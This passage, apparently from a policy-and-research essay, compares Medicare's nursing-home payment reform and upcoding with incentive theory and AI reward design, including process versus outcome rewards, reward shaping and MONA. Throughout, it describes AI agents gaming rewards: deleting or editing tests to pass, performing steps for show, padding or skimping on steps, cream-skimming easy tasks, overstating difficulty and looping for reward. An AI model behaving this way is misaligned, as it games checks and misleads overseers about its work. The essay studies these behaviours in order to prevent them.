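While therapy fell, patients' recorded diagnoses began to make them look sicker. *Too Sick to be True* (Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues, 2026) compares two lists of diagnoses for the same patient, one from the hospital's claim and one from the nursing facility that admitted the patient within three days. Because little about a patient changes in that time and PDPM does not affect what the hospital earns, the hospital lists indicate how recording would have changed without the reform. The study covers almost 4.9 million such transfers and measures the reform's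 effects from October 2018, when Medicare finalized the new rules and facilities began to prepare.

The nursing facilities' lists grew by 0.83 diagnoses more than the hospitals' lists did, a relative rise of 7.1 percent from their starting average of 11.7. Excluding the year of preparation, the rise is 10.6 percent. A simple before-and-after count would have exaggerated the effect, because the raw average rose from 11.7 to 14.5, and less than half of that increase remains after subtracting the growth in the hospitals' lists. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the two groups' lists were not moving quite in parallel before the announcement.

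For-profit facilities added 0.86 diagnoses, compared with 0.70 at the others. In the main analysis, this difference could be due to chance. It is clearer in the analysis that excludes the year of preparation, where for-profit status is associated with a further 2.8 percent increase in diagnoses. In both analyses, for-profit facilities' scores rose more on an index that weights illnesses by how well they predict death.

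These figures could reflect fuller recording of real illnesses or upcoding. A claim has room for 25 diagnoses but requires only one, and under the old system a facility had little financial reason to record the rest. Amaravadi and colleagues conclude that their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the detail suggests that facilities improved their record-keeping broadly instead of targeting only the codes that pay. The biggest increase was in recorded weight loss, which rose by 9.8 percentage points from 3.8 percent of patients. None of the study's weight-loss codes is on Medicare's list of higher-paying conditions, though weight loss can accompany treatments that do raise payment, such as intravenous feeding.

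Other evidence is harder to explain innocently. According to CMS, facilities reported malnutrition, which does count towards payment, in 5 percent of stays before the reform and 47 percent in fiscal year 2024. Research slides published by LTCCC (2024), an advocacy group for nursing-home residents, report that the companies with the most excess therapy under the old rules later billed for more additional illnesses than other companies. This suggests that skill at billing under one payment rule carries over to the next, although a company with a good billing department might also record real illnesses more accurately.

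A 2025 study by Geng and others, which MedPAC summarizes, found that hospitals' measures of patients' illness stayed level while nursing facilities' measures rose. This rules out sicker patients as the main cause of the rise, but fuller recording and upcoding both remain possible. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine a sample of patients independently. For an AI agent that labels its own bugs, planting bugs of known severity would serve the same purpose.

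### Whether patients were worse off

If the lost therapy was unnecessary, patients should have done as well without it. The two main studies find little overall change in patient outcomes but support different conclusions about the therapy itself.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Prusynski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 201,084 with a hip fracture | 3.5 million stays of all kinds |
| Period | January 2018 to March 2020 | January 2018 to September 2021 |
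| Method | Looks for a jump on October 1, 2019 | Compares periods, adjusting for patients and facilities, then separates out the part linked to therapy |
| Overall effect of the reform | No significant change in hospitalization or daily functioning | Successful discharge up 1.0 percentage point; readmission down 0.2 |
| Part linked to less therapy | Not estimated | Successful discharge down 4.3 points; readmission up 2.7 |

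Rahman and colleagues interpret their result as a "right-sizing" of therapy. They estimate that hospitalization within 40 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 1.5-point fall to a 2.1-point rise. About a fifth of patients returned to hospital before the reform, so the study could have missed a 10% relative increase in that rate. A later study by Geng and others followed about two million patients up to February 2020 and found no significant change in rehospitalization or deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient-driven payments increase SNF coding, expenses*. It also found that Medicare paid $665 more per episode.

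Prusynski and colleagues asked how patients would have fared if therapy had not fallen. Their outcome, successful discharge, means that a patient went home and stayed alive and out of institutions for 30 days. They used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through some intermediate step (here, therapy minutes) and a part that does not:

1. They estimated the total effect of the reform on successful discharge, which was +1.0 point.
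2. They estimated how far the reform reduced therapy minutes, and how discharge varied with minutes among otherwise similar patients. The product of these two estimates is the indirect effect, −4.3 points.
3. The remainder is the direct effect, 1.0 − (−4.3) = +5.3 points, which stands for everything else that changed.

The second step is the riskiest because it assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both therapy and discharge. Stronger or more determined patients can get through more therapy and are also more likely to go home regardless of the therapy's effect. The researchers adjusted for illness, age and functioning on admission, but Medicare's records do not capture everything a therapist sees. If such traits matter, the calculation overstates the benefit of therapy. Multiplying the estimates also assumes that a minute of therapy is equally useful in both periods, but the minutes most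 likely to be cut were those that facilities had added to reach a threshold. A change in how the records measured minutes makes the result less reliable still.

If the direct effect were causal, the parts of the reform other than the cut in therapy would have raised successful discharge by more than five percentage points within five months. Better nursing for complex patients might explain some of that increase, but the researchers say that the figure may reflect unmeasured differences and that all the results should be treated as associations. Some patients plausibly lost useful therapy, and the estimated loss was greatest for those with moderate difficulty in daily activities, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

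LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2024) reports that patients of "opportunistic" companies, which overbill systematically, were 67 percent more likely to develop pressure ulcers and nearly 10 percent more likely to die within 90 days of leaving. Companies that overbill may also be badly run in other ways, so this comparison between companies is weak evidence about the effect of the payment change.

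### Medicare's attempt to correct for coding

Medicare intended the new system to cost the same as the old one, so when payments came out higher, CMS cut the rates by 4.6 percent over two years. The severity of illness recorded in the coding continued to rise, and in April 2026 CMS asked for comments on a further correction. The law lets CMS remove the effect of coding changes that do not reflect real changes in patients. It does not have to prove dishonesty, because recording the same illnesses more fully also raises payment without raising the cost of care.

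CMS estimated how severe the average case would have looked without the new incentive. It used hospital claims, items in the nursing facilities' own assessments that do not affect payment, and trends from before the reform. For nursing, the expected severity index was 1.485 and the actual one was 1.661, which implies a cut of 10.6 percent in that part of the rate. For speech therapy, the implied cut is 15.9 percent. The rates for physical and occupational therapy would rise by 3 to 4 percent. This makes sense, because a longer list of secondary diagnoses does not move a patient into a better-paying category for those two therapies.

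A single correction to all parts of the rate would cut total payments by 3.6 percent, or about $1.1 billion a year at 2024 spending levels. MedPAC preferred separate corrections to the parts where coding had grown. Either approach would apply to every facility, so one that had never exaggerated a diagnosis would lose the same percentage as one that did so routinely, which would give it more reason to start exaggerating.

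According to HFMA's *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), some providers objected that the new system was designed to produce fuller records. Others said that hospitals were sending them sicker patients, or that pandemic data had distorted the estimate. Geng and others found no sign that patients were arriving sicker, but their data end in February 2020, so the finding doesn't cover later years. The final rule, published on July 31, 2026, made no correction and raised the basic rates by 2.4 percent. In its announcement, CMS (2026) promised only to consider the comments for future rules.

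## Choosing what earns the reward

When Medicare stopped paying nursing homes for therapy minutes, it chose to pay based on recorded diagnoses instead. Economists have studied the general problem of choosing what to reward since the 1970s, and AI researchers have since proved related results about rewarding steps and outcomes. The economic results assume an agent that dislikes effort or has preferences of its own, while the AI results mostly assume that the outcome reward is correct. A developer can rely on each result only as far as its assumptions fit the task.

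### Which signals deserve weight

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a payer who already sees the result should base pay on something else as well. In the model, an agent chooses how hard to work. The payer sees the result x, which depends on the agent's effort a and on luck, and may also see a further signal y. The signal is useless if the joint probability of result and signal splits into two factors:

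f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in h and the signal only in g, so once the payer knows the result, the signal adds no information about effort. If the probability does not split in this way, both sides can do better with a contract that uses the signal, however noisy it is.

Suppose an agent fixes bugs carefully half the time. Its careful attempts pass the tests 80 percent of the time and its careless ones 40 percent, so a failed attempt has a 25 percent chance of being careful. The log also records whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing the code, which it does in 90 percent of careful attempts and 30 percent of careless ones, whether or not they pass. If a failed attempt includes this step, the chance that it was careful rises to 50 percent, because 0.2 × 0.9 equals 0.6 × 0.3. The reward should therefore give some weight to this step, but none to the hour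 at which the attempt ran, unless careful and careless attempts tend to run at different hours.

Holmstrom gives the example of a repair worker whose effort affects how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also stop because a part the worker doesn't maintain fails. If the payer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the worker more when it was the other part. Similarly, a developer can discard attempts that failed because the test server crashed. Holmstrom shows that such information is still valuable if the payer collects it only after bad results, or at random.

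The theorem assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and that the agent is risk-averse. An AI agent in training is not risk-averse, but noise still increases the number of attempts the developer needs to separate good steps from lucky ones. An informative signal can reduce that number.

A more serious problem is that the agent in this model chooses only how much effort to make, whereas a real agent can produce the signal without doing the work. Once the developer rewards reproducing the bug, the agent may learn to run the reproduction and ignore the result. Careless attempts will then include this step as often as careful ones, so finding it in the log will no longer help the developer tell them apart. Similarly, therapy minutes were probably a better sign of what patients needed before Medicare started paying for them.

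### Effort moves to what is measured

In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), a Nobel Prize lecture, Holmstrom recalled moving from models narrowly focused on performance pay to models of employees with several tasks. The best known is in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of its examples, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures imperfectly, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each point of measured performance. The best α is:

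α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes as the teacher puts more effort into the other. The denominator contains the teacher's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the test, σ². If either is zero, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to its numerator.

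Suppose a little more effort is worth 10 on the measured task and 8 on the unmeasured one. If the tasks do not interact, C₁₂ is zero and the best reward is 10. If effort on one task makes the other harder, with C₁₂ / C₂₂ at 0.5, the best reward falls to 6. If effort on one makes the other easier, with the ratio at −0.5, the best reward rises to 14. A developer who rewards passing tests therefore needs to know how other valued work, such as keeping the code readable, interacts with passing them, as well as how accurate the tests are.

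The best bonus can even be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that contracts for home remodeling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. In their model, the job is worthless without attention to details that the owner cannot measure. For a fixed wage, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and divide it between speed and details as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed draws all of the contractor's attention away from the details, so a fixed wage is best even if the contractor does not mind risk.

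Leaving the measure out of an agent's reward in training is the counterpart of paying a worker a fixed wage, and it lets the agent keep the habits it already has. This may suit a model that already writes readable code and might lose the habit if trained hard on test results. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A developer could likewise train one model on test results and have a second model, never trained on them, review the code for readability.

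Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI. Their agent spreads a limited budget of effort over many qualities, of which the developer evaluates only some. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality a weight:

- evaluated quality: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- unevaluated quality: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the quality's value to the developer, r is now its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent pursues the reward rather than the developer's real aims. Suppose a developer values passing tests, readability and security equally, with w = 1 for each, but rewards only passing tests, with r = 2. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. It puts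 82 percent into passing tests and 9 percent into each of the others, whereas the developer would want a third in each.

Wang and Huang define a distortion index as the agent's weight on a quality divided by the true weight, and they propose calculating it before deployment to see which qualities an agent will neglect. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unevaluated quality, and that it puts in less under fairly general conditions. The proof assumes that effort on one quality never improves another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for such improvement, which is common in programming, where readable code is often easier to get through its tests.

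They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use. Each tool adds a quality to check, which is whether the agent uses it properly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If all pairs interact, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. A developer who checks three qualities per tool covers at most 55 percent of the qualities with 10 tools and 6 percent with 100.

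Wang and Huang conclude that distortion also grows as coverage falls, but their proof does not establish this. In their model, an agent that is evaluated on no qualities gives each one the weight (1 − λ) × w. These weights are in the same proportions as the developer's, so the agent divides its effort as the developer would want. The distortion depends on both how many qualities the developer leaves out and how strongly it rewards the ones it covers.

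### When the supervisor does not know the right steps

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows Canada well, so it can tell its project manager there what to do, check that it gets done, and pay a salary with a small bonus. It may have little idea how to run a project in Armenia, so the manager there makes the decisions and earns pay tied to the project's profit.

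In the simplest version of the model, the manager can work on one of two activities. Their returns vary independently around the same average, with standard deviation σ. The manager knows which is better and the company does not. If the company pays for effort, the manager picks whichever activity is more pleasant, and the company gets the average return. If it pays for results, the manager picks the better activity, which on average returns σ/√π more, or about 0.56σ. Paying for results is worthwhile when:

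σ / √π > (cost of measuring results − cost of measuring effort) + B / 2

Prendergast assumes that B, the manager's private benefit from the more pleasant activity, is small. If B is negligible and measuring results costs $20,000 more than measuring effort, the company should pay for results once σ exceeds about $35,400. With three possible activities, the threshold drops to about $23,600. The case for rewarding results is therefore stronger when there are more possible approaches and the supervisor knows less about which will work.

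Standard theory predicts weaker performance pay in risky settings, because workers want compensation for bearing the risk. Prendergast surveyed the evidence and found little support for this prediction. Among eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no clear relation. In all three studies of sharecropping, sharecroppers kept a larger share of the crop where risk was higher, and three of five studies of franchising found that it was more common in riskier settings. But Prendergast built the model to explain this pattern, so the pattern is not an independent test of it.

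Fixing a routine bug in a familiar program resembles the Canadian project, since an experienced reviewer can list the right steps in advance. If a program has become slow and nobody knows why, rewarding the outcome lets the agent use an approach the reviewer would not have listed. But unlike Prendergast's manager, an agent in training doesn't already know which activity is better. It has to find out by trying, and it learns nothing from an approach it never tries.

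The model's conclusion also depends on a good measure of results. Prendergast notes that it can reverse if accounts are easier to doctor in Armenia than in Canada. An agent working on an unfamiliar program with few tests poses the same danger, because that is where the reviewer knows least about the right steps and the results are also easiest to fake.

Conrad (2016), in *The Theory of Value-Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care*, recommends weighting process measures more heavily than outcome measures. Doctors have more control over what they do than over whether a patient recovers. Health outcomes can also take a long time to appear, and a payer that judges a doctor on a few patients will often reward luck. Conrad limits this advice to processes that good evidence links to better health, and recommends measures broad enough to discourage doctors from "treating to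 the test." The reasons for favoring process measures apply more strongly to an agent that gives medical advice than to a coding agent, whose developer can rerun a task many times and see the results within minutes.

### Blending the two rewards

*Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) models a doctor who decides how many services a patient receives. The doctor cares about both the patient and the hospital's profit, but gives the patient too little weight. A fixed price can then lead to too few services, while reimbursing the hospital's costs leads to too many. The paper finds that a mixture of the two works better than either in a variety of circumstances. The mixture also weakens the incentive to admit patients unnecessarily or reclassify them, and it reduces the hospital's risk.

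The mixture is the formula introduced earlier, payment = p + s × c, in which the insurer repays a share s of the cost. A short calculation shows why it can help. Suppose the doctor treats a dollar of benefit to the patient as worth θ dollars of profit. Another dollar of care costs the hospital 1 − s dollars, so the doctor keeps adding care until θ times its benefit falls to 1 − s. Ideally, the doctor would stop when another dollar of care brings exactly a dollar of benefit. The two stopping points coincide when:

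s = 1 − θ

If θ is 0.6, the insurer should repay 40 percent of costs. With a pure fixed price, the doctor would stop while another dollar of care still brought $1.67 of benefit. With full repayment, the doctor would continue until more care brought no benefit. But θ differs among doctors, and the insurer may not know it. Ma and Mak report that even complicated mixed payments may then fall short of the ideal.

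In 1999 Quebec offered doctors a mixed payment as an alternative to the existing system. According to Ma and Mak, those who chose it provided 6.15 percent fewer services and spent 3.81 percent more time with each patient. Because these doctors chose the mixed payment themselves, the figures may not hold for others. A laboratory experiment avoided this problem. Medical and other students provided too many services under cost reimbursement and too few under a fixed price, and came closest to the best amount for the patient under a mixture.

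In the bug example, a blended reward could give 4.5 points per fixed bug plus 0.5 per step, with the same deduction of 1 point for each step taken. Fixing all 100 bugs earns 450 + 450 = 900 points, which again equals the deduction for the 900 steps. The table compares the agent's net points under this blend and under scheme B. The last row assumes the bug still counts as fixed.

| | Scheme B: 9 per fixed bug | Blend: 4.5 per fixed bug, 0.5 per step |
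|---|---|---|
| Each minor bug (5 steps) | +4 | +2 |
| Each major bug (25 steps) | −16 | −8 |
| Fixing only the 80 minor bugs | +320 | +160 |
| Each padded step | −1 | −0.5 |
| Each skipped step | +1 | +0.5 |

The blend halves the gain from cream-skimming and skimping, but also the penalty for padding. If the developer repaid the full cost of each step, the agent would gain nothing from cream-skimming and lose nothing by padding. The economist Newhouse describes the share of cost that a provider bears as the essence of the trade-off between selection and efficiency.

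There is a catch for anyone who copies this blend into training. Every number in its column is exactly half the number beside it, because:

4.5 × bugs − 0.5 × steps = ½ × (9 × bugs − steps)

Ellis and McGuire's doctor responds to such a change because the financial incentive shrinks while concern for the patient stays the same. An agent trained only on this reward has nothing else to weigh against it. Halving every score leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged, so the agent's best behavior is the same as under scheme B. The most the change could do is slow learning, and some training algorithms rescale scores in a way that cancels this effect.

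The blend can change what the agent learns when the reward includes something the blend does not halve. Suppose a reviewer gives 0.7 points for a final check that takes one step. Under scheme B, the agent loses 1 point for that step, so it learns to skip the check. Under the blend, it loses only 0.5 points, so it learns to do the check. But if the reviewer also gives 0.7 points for a useless check that looks thorough, the agent learns to do that under the blend too.

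A developer with no such extra term can instead change the ratio between the reward for a fix and the deduction for a step. If a fix earns 9 points, a one-step test that raises the chance of a correct fix by 8 percentage points adds 0.72 points on average. The agent will skip the test if the deduction is 1 point per step and run it if the deduction is 0.5. A 25-step bug is worth fixing only if the deduction is less than 0.36 points per step. The agent would no longer break even on the list, but this doesn't matter in training.

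A company that sells an agent's work is closer to Ellis and McGuire's doctor, because it may care about its reputation whatever the contract pays. A customer who reimburses half of the company's computing costs therefore weakens its reason to skimp. Ma and Mak describe a model by Eggleston in which a bonus for one measurable quality leads the provider to neglect another. The insurer can partly offset this neglect by bearing more of the cost, which is a reason to combine a quality bonus with blended payment.

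### Step rewards that keep the best result best

AI researchers usually start with an outcome reward, take it to be correct, and look for step rewards that would help an agent learn faster. The risk is that the step rewards also change which policy is best, a policy being the agent's rule for choosing actions. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state of the task a number Φ, called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

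F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The factor γ discounts later rewards and is 1 if the designer values early and late rewards equally. In the bug example, the potential could be 0 at the start, 2 once the agent has reproduced the bug, 5 once it has found the cause, and 0 again when the task ends. The agent would then receive 2 points, receive 3 more, and lose 5 at the end.

With γ at 1, the extra rewards over an attempt of T steps add up as follows:

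[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. All attempts at a task start in the same state and end with a potential of 0, so the extra rewards add the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to each attempt's total. This cannot change which policy has the highest average total. The potentials also cancel with discounting, where each extra reward is also multiplied by a power of γ.

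An agent that loses track of the cause and finds it again loses 3 points and regains them, but a flat bonus of 3 for each discovery would reward going back and forth. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal received a reward for progress, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of this sort to step rewards that do not come from a potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any change other than adding a potential-based reward or rescaling the original one may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

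Potential-based rewards help only some training methods. The simple method described earlier would gain nothing, because the added constant disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. A method that credits each step with the rewards that follow it can learn sooner which steps make progress. With either method, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the outcome reward, even if that policy is to pass the tests by deleting them.

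Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a condition that covers step rewards of any form. Following the step rewards always leads to the best outcome if and only if, for every history h of the task so far:

best actions by step reward at h ⊆ best actions by outcome at h

Every action that maximizes the total of present and future step rewards must also maximize the expected outcome. Suppose an agent nets 0.2 points per approved step, as in scheme A. Reading the error log leads to 5 approved steps and a 90 percent chance of a fix. Rewriting the whole module leads to 12 approved steps and a 60 percent chance. The agent earns 2.4 points for rewriting and only 1 for reading the log, and a reviewer could honestly approve every step on both paths. The requirement also rules out ties between a good and a bad action, because an agent that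 is indifferent between them may choose the bad one.

This condition follows almost directly from the definitions, and a developer who could check it everywhere would already know the best action in every situation. It is more useful as a spot check, in which a developer collects situations where the right next step is known and sees whether the step rewards favor it. Wu and colleagues did something similar with an artificial task whose best moves they could compute. In the task, an agent pays to consult unreliable tools before guessing a hidden answer. When they made the step rewards agree better with the best moves, the agents' choices shifted accordingly.

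### Learning from results alone

A developer might add step rewards simply because one number at the end of a long attempt seems too little to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions this disadvantage is limited. Their idea resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from many receipts that show only totals:

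1. Collect attempts, each with its list of steps and one total reward.
2. Find the step rewards whose sums come closest to those totals.
3. Train the agent as if these estimated step rewards had been given all along.

The theorem limits how wrong the estimated rewards can be about a policy's average reward. Leaving out a constant factor:

error ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M / δ) / n)

H is the number of steps in an attempt, n is the number of attempts, M is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that pair.

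If one step is valued too high and another too low, the errors could in principle cancel out in the total. But they cannot cancel out in every attempt if many attempts reach the same state by different routes and continue from it in different ways. The data therefore need to cover only individual steps, not every possible sequence of steps.

Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in H. To keep the limit on the error fixed, n has to grow with the cube of H, so attempts that are five times as long require 125 times as many attempts. This is an upper limit, and the real requirement may be much lower. The theorem rules out a disadvantage that grows exponentially with the number of steps, but not one large enough to matter in practice.

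The result assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, that the true reward model is among the candidates, that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that coverage is good. Coverage is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. If the state is all the text so far, two attempts rarely share a state, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then becomes coverage of whole attempts. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 25 steps, it is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as likely to produce the whole sequence. The theorem is more reassuring where a developer can describe the task with states that recur, such as "bug reproduced, cause unknown."

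Jia and colleagues also consider the case where a developer can restart the agent from the middle of a task and measure how often it succeeds. Suppose that from a certain point the agent fixes the bug 40 percent of the time, but 60 percent of the time if it first reads the error log. The difference, +0.2, is the advantage of reading the log. Rewarding each step with its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged if the estimates are accurate, whereas rewarding it with the success rate that follows, here 60 percent, can favor a worse policy. Using the advantage, the developer can reward individual steps without having a person judge them.

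The theorem assumes the recorded totals are correct, so it does not protect against a faulty reward. If an agent can earn the full reward by editing the tests, the estimated step rewards for test editing will be high, and more data will make that estimate more precise. In the theorem, step rewards and outcome rewards measure the same thing in different detail. A reviewer who rejects an edit to the tests adds a judgment that the totals do not contain, which is the kind of process supervision Ought had in mind. The theorem also leaves out the cost of collecting feedback and the problem of getting an agent to try good approaches, and it does not guarantee that current training algorithms learn from outcomes as efficiently as they could.

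### Questions to answer before choosing

A designer can turn the assumptions behind these results into questions about a particular task. The suggested responses are inferred from the theory and have not been tested.

1. **Can someone pass the outcome check without doing the task?** The designer should try it, or ask a colleague to. If it is easy, the check needs repair before the agent trains on it, because neither potential-based rewards nor more data will help.
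2. **Do reviewers know the right steps in advance?** Several reviewers can mark the same steps separately, without seeing the results. If they disagree, or if the steps they approve do not lead to better results, an outcome-level reward is the better starting point.
3. **How soon does the result arrive, and how much of it is luck?** Slow or noisy results favor rewarding steps, provided that there is good evidence linking those steps to the result.
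4. **Can the agent produce a rewarded step without its substance?** If it can run a test and ignore the answer, the reward should depend on what the agent does with the answer.
5. **Which valued qualities does the reward leave out?** If they compete with the rewarded work, the designer can weaken the reward or give those qualities to a separate agent. If they help with the rewarded work, a stronger reward may improve both.
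6. **What does an extra step cost the agent?** If the reward charges for steps, the designer should work out which useful checks and which long tasks become unprofitable.
7. **Can the agent choose its tasks, give up on them, or report how hard they are?** If so, the designer should expect cream-skimming under a flat reward with costly steps, and upcoding under a reward that rises with the difficulty the agent reports.

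## Rewarding each action: gains and padding

By rewarding each action, a developer can encourage the good steps in a failed attempt and discourage the bad steps in a successful one. Researchers have measured how much this helps, mostly in mathematics, where software can check the final answers and people can check the working. Feedback on steps clearly improves models that evaluate finished work. It helps less reliably in training an agent, because the agent can learn to produce steps that score well but don't help complete the task.

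### What feedback on steps buys

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. They trained one version of a language model on its own attempts that reached the right answer, and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer rested on at least one step that human raters judged wrong.

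| Method of choosing among 96 attempts | Error | Trained on final answers | Trained on human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Wrong answer | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Most common answer | Right answer, flawed reasoning | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Reward model's choice | Wrong answer | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Reward model's choice | Right answer, flawed reasoning | 12.4% | 4.4% |

Learning from human solutions made little difference to the final answers but a large difference to the reasoning. A tutor needs correct answers and sound reasoning, and checking only the final answer cannot detect flawed reasoning that leads to a correct answer. The reasoning figures are noisy, though. The 12.4 percent figure would fall to 2.1 percent if a step counted as wrong only when both raters agreed, and rise to 22.8 percent if one rater's judgment were enough.

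The reward model in the lower rows was trained only on whether each final answer was right. Yet its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels. When Uesato and colleagues used these scores to train a model, flawed reasoning fell to 5.5 percent, with no human solutions beyond five examples in the prompt. They warn that this result may be specific to their problems. In grade-school arithmetic, it is presumably hard to reach the right answer through wrong steps.

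*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first error. A process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it reached 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

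The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of feedback differed. Their large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people, and feedback on steps still worked better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called the result a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Here, the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better, at least in mathematics.

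But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that a judge trained on step labels is better at evaluating existing work. Training an agent against such a judge also gives the agent many chances to find work that the judge overrates.

### The return to final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a developer could substantially improve a model's mathematical reasoning without judging its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that earned reward only for a correct final answer and for following the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for steps or outcomes in reasoning tasks, because it had found that such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training and that retraining them took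 substantial resources. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the original report also listed process reward models among its failed attempts. DeepSeek had found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

Rewarding only the answer left the model's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance in order to add a reward for the share of words in the target language, a quality of the process that the answer check did not measure.

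Later comparisons have not settled the matter. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on the same grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty for excessive length. Training on this reward alone gave 63.7 percent accuracy, compared with 53.8 percent for rewarding only the final answer. Combining the two rewards, with 10 percent of the weight on steps, did worse than either, at 49.3 percent.

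However, the model trained only on steps reasoned worse than the model trained on answers. In a sample of 45 questions, its solutions ran about 6.5 steps longer than the reference solutions, compared with 3.6 for the other model, and only 22 percent of its reasoning was logically sound, compared with 40 percent. This reverses the pattern that Uesato and colleagues found, probably because the step reward compared numbers with a reference and did not require one step to follow from another. The sample is small, but it suggests that the benefit of process supervision depends on what the supervisor checks.

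Long tasks make step rewards more attractive for agents, but also harder to get right. *RSPO* (2026) notes that agents often learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of many exchanges with their environment. Outcome rewards can also let step quality fall. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tracked a step-quality score, not used in training, on a coding task with several rounds. The reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. The lower step score need not be a loss, since a step that looks poor on its own, such as a failed trial, may give the agent information it needs.

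Current checkers are also much worse at judging an agent's steps than at judging mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a step-checker using only labels for final outcomes, so nobody had to label individual steps. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution. On records of agents at work, it located the first error 49 percent of the time, up from 44 percent before training. The two tests use different scoring formulas, but the gap is wide. Outcome labels teach a checker less about an agent's steps because those steps can all be reasonable and still fail to complete the task, whereas in mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly settles whether the answer is right.

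### Approval in place of results

Step rewards can serve another purpose, which is to stop an agent from using an early step to rig a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for the rewards that come after it. Under MONA the credit for a step has only two parts:

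credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases its approval of each step on how useful it expects the step to be for the rest of the task, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by making plans whose value the overseer can see.

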